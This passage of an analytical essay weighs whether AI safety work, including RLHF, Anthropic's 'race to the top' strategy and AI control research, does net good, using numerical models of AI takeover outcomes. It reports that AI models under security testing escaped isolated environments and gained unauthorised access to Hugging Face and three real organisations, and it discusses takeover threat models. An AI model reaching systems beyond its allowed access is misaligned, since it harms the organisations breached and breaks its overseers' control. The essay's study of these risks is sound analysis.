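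Habryka doubted that others were bound to develop RLHF soon. He wrote that when ChatGPT appeared, Anthropic was the only other organisation focused on making AI more capable that had set up its own RLHF training, and its staff came partly from OpenAI. He overlooked DeepMind, which had published Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, two months earlier. That makes a long wait for RLHF less likely, although Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, had moved to DeepMind by then. Christiano thought the team that built ChatGPT would obviously have found RLHF or an equally good method. Habryka didn't count that team as independent evidence, since its leader also cared about safety.

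### Companies founded to make AI safer

A company that builds some of the most capable AI systems can affect the pace of the field much more than a single method can. Two of the leading such companies began partly out of concern for safety.

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit, and its founders said they wanted to develop AI to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing to earn a financial return. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned of a race that would leave no time for adequate safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did.

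Amodei was a pioneer of GPT-3 at OpenAI, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). He and six colleagues left to start Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted a different approach to developing safer AI, according to CBS News' *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends so much time warning*. Amodei explains the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic would build AI carefully, publish its safety methods for others to adopt, and show that a responsible company could succeed. Competitors would have to match it to attract customers and staff, which he calls a "race to the top". He concluded that such a company could make the overall risk from AI lower than if it didn't exist, which amounts to claiming that b is larger than h.

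His main evidence comes from recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

Anthropic's leaders also think it matters which country builds powerful AI first. Jack Clark (2025), another of its founders, told a US House committee that winning the race was necessary, and that authoritarian countries would build authoritarianism into their AI whatever individual engineers wanted. In a paper on what the world might look like in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

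Critics accuse both companies of intensifying the race they were worried about. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic runs two races at once, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, and that it draws its competitors into both. He considers Anthropic's own standards badly inadequate, so he thinks better practices across the industry don't make up for a faster race. He overstates Amodei's position when he presents the second race as something Amodei admits. Amodei denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but he accepts that the race to the top works better for the company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

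Mowshowitz also points out that, according to Amodei, the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. This suggests that a company could keep some of b while reducing h by matching the leaders' models without ever releasing a better one.

Defenders against the charge usually reply that others would have built the systems anyway. Amodei assumes that many organisations can build powerful AI, so he thinks the important question is *how* they build it. The history of the technology partly supports him. As Christiano notes, ordinary researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. But Alec Radford was at OpenAI when he introduced the kind of training that GPT models use. Christiano says this work had nothing to do with alignment, though OpenAI might not have existed without its founders' concern about safety.

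### Why nobody can measure the ratio

To find b/h for Anthropic, we would have to compare the actual world with one in which its founders never started the company. We would need to know how many months Anthropic has brought powerful AI forward and what share of the total risk its influence on safety has removed.

Suppose the risk from AI would otherwise be 10%, and r is still 0.2 percentage points per month. If Anthropic has sped up the field by one month and removed a tenth of the risk, the net effect is to lower the risk by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 percentage points. If it has sped up the field by a year and removed a twentieth of the risk, the net effect is to raise the risk by 2.4 − 0.5 = 1.9 percentage points. Both scenarios are consistent with everything observed so far.

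We can't learn much from other companies about whether Anthropic sped up AI development. They moved faster after 2021, but they also had better chips and far more money. All of them were competing with Anthropic, so we can't see how an AI company would behave without that competition. We also don't know what Anthropic's founders would have done otherwise. If they had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made it faster, more careful, or both.

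In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. This compares Anthropic's progress with and without AI tools, but estimating m requires a comparison with how the field would progress if Anthropic didn't exist. The evidence for b is also weak. Amodei's account of recruitment comes from the person with the largest stake in it, and Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise a safety practice to fit in.

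### Competition and safety promises in 2026

If the race to the top works, other companies should move towards Anthropic's standards, but in February 2026 Anthropic weakened its own standards, bringing them closer to those of other companies. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic had promised under its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that promise. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the world might be less safe (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

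This is the argument that others would build it anyway, applied to a pause. Every competitor can make this argument about the others, so whether a pause would do harm depends on how close the rivals are and how much weaker their protections are. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and added regular risk reports. The new policy therefore kept everything that was already contributing to b, but removed a limit on how far Anthropic would go in speeding up the field. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders thought the company had broken its word, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

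Seven months later, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and that this is starting to happen at Anthropic too. He proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.
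2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should slow down and said OpenAI would also adopt outside evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed the call too, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. OpenAI's decision is some of the better evidence for a race to the top, since a competitor publicly agreed to copy a safety practice within days. But Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that Anthropic had promised only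 to let others watch it, and that every step that would slow AI down depended on somebody else.

In November Anthropic began a trial in which it waits 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring all leading companies to wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, observes that safety work is exempt and that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. This is a serious problem because a rule that exempts research based on its purpose can't catch that research's unintended effects. RLHF, for example, would presumably have qualified.

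### Safety tests that breached real organisations

AI companies test how well their models can break into computer systems so they know what safeguards the models need. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped an isolated environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). In the most serious incident, the model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. The test machines had internet access by mistake, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew.

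Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. Few virus laboratories can report both how many accidents they had and how much work they did, so AI testing has better data in this respect. But the rate applies to particular models and a particular mistake, and Anthropic learned of the incidents only because it looked for them after OpenAI's disclosure. A more capable model might do far more damage in a single run.

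Amodei says that nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack and that the economic damage was minimal, but he is worried about what the same behaviour could do in a stronger system. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The incidents also made the companies more cautious. Both paused some of their work, and Amodei says the Hugging Face attack was one of two things that convinced him the industry must slow down. On the earlier illustrative figure, a month's delay across the whole field would lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points if people used the time to prepare, which could easily outweigh the harm the tests did. But the tests may not deserve credit for this, because the companies might have slowed down anyway as AI progress accelerated, or they might fix the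 faulty setup, consider the problem solved and make up the lost time. Each repeated warning is also worth less, and failed tests become more dangerous as models become more capable.

### Deliberate delay

Slowing down on purpose also has side effects. Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision and that the company has used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems. A six-week delay across the whole field would lower the risk by about 0.28 percentage points on the same illustrative figure, but when one company waits alone, its rivals keep working, so the field loses much less than six weeks. The rivals may also catch up. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably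 lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back an earlier model from February to June, and reports that the company warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. If a careful company loses its lead to a careless one, the delay could raise the risk it was meant to lower, and Amodei has the same worry about China overtaking the United States. Better chips also keep arriving while a company waits, so an overhang can build up and make its next training run a larger jump.

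## Case: a numerical model of work against AI takeover

The figures for AI safety work in the last section were illustrations, and slightly different ones would have turned several gains into losses. Greaves and MacAskill think that under any reasonable set of probabilities, work on AI risk saves more than 0.001 lives per $100, which is a twenty-fifth of what malaria nets save. DiGiovanni disagrees, and he built a small numerical model in which work against AI takeover can do net harm.

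### The calculation behind the claim

Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey in which 352 leading AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, but they deliberately use a much lower figure, 0.1% over the coming century. They estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1% of this risk. The intended effect is then to reduce the probability of catastrophe by 0.1% × 1%, or 10⁻⁵, for $1 billion, and by 10⁻¹² for $100. In expectation, spending $100 would save a trillion lives on their main estimate of 10²⁴ future people, and 100 lives on their restricted estimate of 10¹⁴.

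To bring the result down to 0.001 lives, they have to use the restricted estimate, cut the risk from AI to 0.001%, and suppose that $1 billion prevents only 0.001% of that:

10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁷ = 0.001

(The last factor is $100 as a share of $1 billion.) They find this combination unreasonable, though they admit this is contentious. They are more confident that nobody should adopt it as a single best estimate than that every reasonable *set* of assignments excludes it.

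All three assumptions shrink the benefit without adding a harm. A side effect can produce the same result without these more pessimistic assumptions about b. On the restricted estimate with the original 10⁻⁵, spending $100 saves 0.001 lives if h is 99.999% of b. If h is 1% larger than b, spending $100 causes a net loss of one life, or ten billion lives on the main estimate.

The low figure for b also leaves very little room for side effects. If each lost month of preparation adds 0.2 percentage points of risk, as the last section assumed, $1 billion of safety work would cancel its own benefit by bringing powerful AI forward by less than four hours. With the surveyed risk of 5% instead of 0.1%, that threshold would rise to about a week. Using a deliberately low b is cautious when comparing safety work with malaria nets, but it doesn't give a cautious estimate of b − h without an upper bound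 on h.

Greaves and MacAskill allow for side effects only qualitatively. They think success is more likely than the opposite, and say their numbers are reasonable even after allowing for considerations nobody has thought of. They accept that such considerations can be serious. For example, a longtermist in the Middle Ages might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, without ever thinking of the benefits of science. They reply that an analyst can add a catch-all possibility for everything she hasn't thought of, and that a choice can be rational on the information available even if more information would change it. Both points seem right, but neither establishes how much of the 1% remains after subtracting the harm.

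The argument requires only that *some* way of spending the money lowers the risk overall, so a list of safety projects that backfire doesn't refute it. A critic has to argue that the same doubt applies to every available project.

### Four outcomes instead of two

DiGiovanni tries to make that broader case. His example is AI control, safeguards intended to stop AI systems from doing serious damage even if they try to. He assumes that civilisation may soon settle into one of a few lasting states, and that work on AI control matters only because it changes the probability of each. He gives each state a range of values and a range for how much the work changes its probability.

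| Outcome | Value | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover: AI systems disempower people, fix their own values in place and settle space | 0 to 1 | −0.02 to +0.01 |
| Benevolent control: fairly benevolent people fix their values in place and settle space | 0.2 to 2 | −0.005 to +0.01 |
| Malevolent control: fairly malevolent people do the same | −0.5 to 0.1 | Whatever makes the four changes add up to zero |
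| Anything else | −0.2 to 1.5 | −0.021 to +0.026 |

"Anything else" includes very different futures, such as a catastrophe after which intelligent life evolves again, a civilisation that settles space before anybody fixes its values, and futures in which nobody from Earth settles space but aliens might. To find the value of the work, we multiply each outcome's value by its change in probability and add the four results.

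He says the numbers are guesses, "pulled out of thin air". He claims that nobody has good grounds for much narrower ranges, so anyone who finds these arbitrary shouldn't replace them with a single number, which would be even more arbitrary.

As in the earlier derivation, the size of the future doesn't affect the sign of any result. The size of the probability changes doesn't affect it either, provided they all shrink by the same factor. This is useful because his changes are very large. A fall of 0.02 in the chance of takeover is 2,000 times what Greaves and MacAskill expect from $1 billion, so it would be a more plausible effect for a whole field of research than for a single project.

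### Where the probability goes

In two of DiGiovanni's examples, the work cuts the chance of takeover by 0.002. Takeover is worth 0.1, benevolent control 0.6 and "anything else" −0.2, and the chance of malevolent control stays the same. In the first example, the whole 0.002 goes to benevolent control:

(−0.002 × 0.1) + (0.002 × 0.6) = −0.0002 + 0.0012 = +0.0010

In the second, only 0.0004 goes to benevolent control, and the other 0.0016 goes to "anything else":

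(−0.002 × 0.1) + (0.0004 × 0.6) + (0.0016 × −0.2) = −0.0002 + 0.00024 − 0.00032 = −0.00028

The work lowers the chance of takeover by 0.002 in both cases. An analyst who measured only that chance would report the same benefit for both, although the second version of the work does harm.

With these values, the work breaks even when 37.5% of the probability it takes from takeover goes to benevolent control and the rest to "anything else". In the second example the share is 20%. So a researcher who wants to defend AI control needs some idea of what usually happens when people avoid a takeover. DiGiovanni finds it plausible that benevolent control would be the usual alternative, which favours the first example, but he doesn't think we can rely on it. A programme that prevents a takeover might also help start a race that ends in a war with new weapons of mass destruction.

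The loss in the second example also depends heavily on valuing "anything else" at −0.2. If it were worth zero, the work would come out slightly ahead, at +0.00004. At 1.5, the top of his range, the result would be +0.0024. "Anything else" includes both a ruinous war and a civilisation that takes its time before fixing any values, and the result depends greatly on which of them the 0.0016 goes to.

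An obvious remedy is to split the heading, and he invites people to try, but he warns that each new distinction multiplies the categories. Ten yes-or-no questions about the future produce 1,024 categories, each of which needs a probability and a value and still covers many different worlds. This is a good objection to expecting a complete model, but it is less convincing against one or two well-chosen splits, because separating extinction from slow, deliberate settlement would already remove much of the spread in this example.

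### The two requirements

DiGiovanni groups the ways this work can go wrong under two requirements. Outcome robustness requires that the target be worth changing, which here means that a lower chance of takeover is an improvement. Implementation robustness requires that the work move the target in the intended direction without effects elsewhere that outweigh the gain. The example with 0.0016 going to "anything else" fails the second requirement because of effects elsewhere.

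He tests the first with another pair of examples. In both, takeover is worth 0.7 and the work lowers its probability by 0.02. Half of that probability goes to benevolent control and nearly all the rest to "anything else", which is worth zero here. If benevolent control is worth 2, the result is +0.0058. If it is worth 0.2, the result is −0.0122, because what usually replaces takeover is then worse than takeover.

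Few people who work on AI safety would accept values like those. DiGiovanni defends them by pointing out that the labels cover very different outcomes. "Takeover" includes both an AI that turns everything in reach into paperclips and one that leaves people a share of the universe. The people who win control may be benevolent by ordinary standards and still lock in their values before thinking hard enough about them.

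Greaves and MacAskill point out that a takeover need not leave an empty universe, since the AI systems might settle the stars in enormous numbers and have welfare that counts morally. They use this to argue that AI safety is worthwhile even for someone who thinks human survival would be bad on balance, because a large civilisation will exist either way and the work improves it. But if those AI systems could have good lives, whether a takeover would be good or bad is also an open question. Preventing one may well still be right, but showing this requires an argument about what the AI systems would be like, not just how many future beings there would be.

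The work could also raise the chance of takeover. AI companies might become complacent after adopting control measures, or the research might speed up AI, as in the last section. In a third pair of examples, takeover is worth nothing, "anything else" is worth 0.5, and work meant to lower the chance of takeover by 0.005 instead raises it by 0.005, at the expense of "anything else". The result falls from +0.0005 to −0.0045.

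DiGiovanni suspends judgment about whether AI control does good because the sign changes within his ranges. Rules for imprecise probabilities differ on such cases. Maximality leaves the two options unranked, while ambiguity-averse rules favour options whose probabilities are better known.

### A margin of ten to one

One might hope that a large enough margin would settle the matter. DiGiovanni has an example against this as well. An intervention moves 10% of the total probability from takeover to benevolent control and 1% from takeover to malevolent control. Everyone agrees that benevolent control is better than takeover and that takeover is better than malevolent control. The good shift is ten times as likely as the bad one, yet the sign is still open, because it depends on the gaps in value between the outcomes. Writing T, B and M for the values of takeover, benevolent control and malevolent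 control, the result is:

0.1 × (B − T) − 0.01 × (T − M)

The intervention does good only if the gap in value between takeover and malevolent control is less than ten times the gap between takeover and benevolent control. He doesn't specify these values, so the ones in this table are only illustrations.

| Takeover | Benevolent control | Malevolent control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.06 − 0.005 = +0.055 |
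| 0.5 | 0.55 | −0.1 | 0.005 − 0.006 = −0.001 |
| 0 | 0.6 | −10 | 0.06 − 0.1 = −0.04 |

This is the same point as the earlier one about a permanent dictatorship that destroys only part of V.

Still, a margin of ten to one is hard to overturn. That would require either a takeover nearly as good as benevolent control (second row) or a malevolent regime far worse than any in DiGiovanni's own ranges (third row). Ten to one should be enough for someone who thinks a takeover would destroy almost everything of value and who doesn't expect human dictators to commit torture on a cosmic scale. But nobody has shown that any real project has such a margin.

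### Acting on a best guess

In August 2026 the EA Forum ran a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that it drew 76 essays. The judges gave first prize to Elliott Thornley but withheld a separate prize of up to $50,000, and said their minds hadn't changed significantly. Their response is weak evidence for the argument, because DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, he credits another, Jesse Clifton, with some of the argument's key points, and the third, Mogensen, had already defended a similar conclusion about malaria nets.

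The most direct reply is to act on a best guess anyway. We could take the middle of each range in the model. The chance of takeover then falls by 0.005, the chances of benevolent control and "anything else" rise by 0.0025 each, and the values of the three are 0.5, 1.1 and 0.65:

(−0.005 × 0.5) + (0.0025 × 1.1) + (0.0025 × 0.65) = +0.0019

So the average favours AI control. But if the value of takeover ranges from 0 to 2, with the same maximum as benevolent control, its midpoint rises to 1 and the result becomes −0.0006. Because the ranges are invented, we learn nothing about AI control from a positive average, and DiGiovanni would say the same of any other way of reducing them to one number.

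One entrant argues that this proves too much. DiGiovanni objects that most consequences of our actions haven't occurred to us in any detail, but the entrant says the same is true of eating a sandwich. DiGiovanni answers that we understand how food affects the body, and that people have a long record of eating sandwiches safely. The entrant replies that nobody has eaten this particular sandwich before, so we are still assuming that the past resembles the present. The entrant thinks predictability declines gradually from dice through elections to the far future, and that DiGiovanni has no reason to draw a line just after elections.

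The entrant is right that there is no sharp line, so the dispute is about degree, and there DiGiovanni has the stronger case. A person has eaten thousands of sandwiches, and good forecasters have seen thousands of their predictions come true or fail, but nobody has yet seen how even one attempt to shape the far future turned out. The same problem weakens another of the entrant's comparisons, with mathematicians who can often tell that a conjecture is true long before anyone proves it. We trust their hunches because later proofs keep confirming them.

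DiGiovanni and the entrant also disagree about small pieces of evidence. Suppose you have no idea whether a pause in AI development would lower the risk of catastrophe, and you learn that an open letter supporting a pause has gone from 34,000 signatures to 40,000. DiGiovanni thinks you should still have no idea. The entrant thinks you have learned something, unless you had expected even more signatures, and that if the other considerations were balanced, you should now lean towards a pause.

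This disagreement matters more when V is large. If the extra signatures move someone's best estimate of the net shift from zero to 10⁻⁸, and V is 10¹⁶, then the entrant's view gives that person a reason worth a hundred million lives, while DiGiovanni's gives none. Neither can prove his intuition to the other. But anyone who acts on best guesses still needs a best guess about h, so this reply doesn't justify judging a project only by its intended effect and the size of the future.

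### Expecting small effects

Another entrant recommends simple, robust arguments for a reason other than Christiano's point about the number of steps. He suggests that, before looking at any evidence, we should expect the difference between two available actions to be small, about the size of the differences within one person's life. Strong evidence can overcome this expectation, so a well-measured benefit, such as the lives saved by bed nets, is barely discounted. Weak evidence hardly changes it, so a speculative chain of events that could make the whole future much better or much worse counts for almost nothing.

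He starts there for a practical reason. He imagines a gambler with no memories who draws 99 balls from a box of 100, finds them all red, and has to bet on the last. If she treated every possible arrangement of red and blue as equally likely at the outset, the last ball has a 50% chance of being red, and she has learned nothing from the draws. If she favoured simple patterns, it is almost certainly red. She may as well bet on red, since on the first assumption no bet is better than any other. Similarly, he thinks we may as well adopt the starting point that makes good decisions possible.

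DiGiovanni rejects wagers of this kind, and his reason applies here. The gambler loses nothing by ignoring the first assumption because it makes all her bets equally good. Severe uncertainty about AI control can't be ignored in the same way, because it leaves open that acting is much worse than not acting.

Even if the entrant is right, his proposal doesn't rescue work against takeover. We can see this by applying the earlier formula for shrinking estimates to Greaves and MacAskill's trillion lives per $100. Suppose that true effects have a standard deviation of one life and that the error in the estimate is as large as the estimate itself:

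10¹² × 1² / (1² + (10¹²)²) ≈ 10⁻¹² lives

Under the entrant's approach, a trillion lives becomes a trillionth of a life, so malaria nets easily come out ahead. His own example of a decision that holds up well is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation. The approach removes speculative side effects from the calculation, but it also removes the speculative benefit of AI safety work.

### When new considerations stop arriving

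A third entrant treats the problem as a shortage of thinking time. In his view, we already have most of the relevant facts but haven't yet put them together, like a chess player who takes a pawn before noticing the trap. Chess programs deal with this by tracking how often their top-ranked move changes. They search longer if it keeps changing, and play it once it has stayed the same for a while.

He turns this into a formula. Let v be our current estimate of how much better one action is than another, and R the total squared movement we still expect in that estimate if we go on thinking. If we can't predict which way our own thinking will push us, the chance that we eventually change sides is at most:

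1 / (1 + v²/R)

If v is three times the square root of R, that is 10%, and if v equals the square root of R, it is 50%. We estimate R from how much recent considerations have changed our views, assuming that people tend to think of the most important ones first.

In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the EA Forum before the competition, someone asked DiGiovanni for his clearest example of a newly noticed consideration reversing a conclusion. He suggested campaigns against eating beef, which look good for animals until one considers that people may eat chicken instead, which takes far more animals for the same amount of meat. The questioner had known about that problem for years, and he felt that the movement's discussions had become more precise since 2016 but had turned up few real surprises. DiGiovanni replied that people often know of a danger in vague terms and give it too little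 weight until they see exactly how it would happen.

Infrequent surprises are mildly good news for the third entrant, but they could also mean that people have stopped looking, as the questioner acknowledged. The formula's author also acknowledges that it shows whether *our* estimate has settled, and a settled estimate can be wrong. This limit matters a lot for AI control, because whether companies become complacent once they have better safeguards depends on how their managers behave, which nobody can work out by thinking for longer.

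Greaves and MacAskill have a fallback for such cases. If no present project is clearly good, a society could pay for research into which projects would be, or save its money until a better opportunity appears. DiGiovanni objects that even these have side effects. Other people might copy the saver and hold back money needed for something urgent, and research into one option might distract from a better one. This shows that h isn't zero for research and saving, but not that it is large, just as Tomasik's spreadsheet didn't show that malaria nets have a large effect on extinction. Research into how companies respond to safeguards, for example, would help estimate the missing number, and it is hard to see how it would do harm on the same scale as a failed attempt at control.

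### Where the threshold lies

DiGiovanni's conclusion depends on our understanding being too coarse to compare two actions, which invites the question of how coarse is too coarse. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, a short story entered in the competition, follows two passengers on a train that will at some point cross into a country where nobody's views about doing good have any justification. Nobody knows where the border is. Each station stands for a judgment, and a passenger who can't accept it should get off before the train reaches it. The stations include:

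1. Don't press a button that is certain to cause human extinction.
2. Stop a superintelligent AI that is trying to kill everyone.
3. Stop the American president from launching a nuclear first strike on Russia.
4. Persuade the American government not to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.
5. Try to persuade it to take the existential risk from nuclear weapons more seriously.
6. Recruit people to work on AI safety in general.

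Even at the second station, preventing the attack could backfire, because humanity might have survived it and been more careful afterwards. Similarly, a forest that never burns can build up fuel for a worse fire. At that station, this effect is negligible compared with the danger. By the fifth station, there are other possible effects too. The campaign could draw attention away from AI, or make the United States more suspicious of Russia and readier to retaliate.

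The story's first station is a problem for the view that we can *never* compare the overall consequences of two actions. A commenter fairly objected that the button is an easy case only because its description includes the long-run result. But the second station doesn't guarantee a result, and stopping the AI still looks clearly right to anyone who thinks extinction would be bad. DiGiovanni doesn't hold the extreme view about comparisons, and accepts that we could justify some with much more evidence and better models.

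DiGiovanni is less clear about which probability assignments belong in a person's set. In *AMA* he calls the bar for a justified comparison very high. He says that nobody has a complete standard for inclusion, and suggests setting probabilities in the usual way but including every option when the choice among several seems arbitrary. This is a weakness because his rule lets a single unfavourable assignment block a recommendation. Greaves and MacAskill call one combination of pessimistic numbers unreasonable, but DiGiovanni's model lets the values and the probability changes vary independently. Any combination within the ranges therefore counts, including one in which takeover is worth more than three times as much as benevolent control. Neither side has a test that would show the other which combinations to exclude.

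The story is meant to show only that a border can be unclear and still exist. The passenger who knows the line best gets off well before the first station that resembles a decision people actually face, though she can't say exactly which stop it was. AI control is one of the later stations, because it works through companies and governments that may respond in ways nobody intended. How late depends on things people could find out, such as whether companies that adopt control measures go on to deploy riskier systems.
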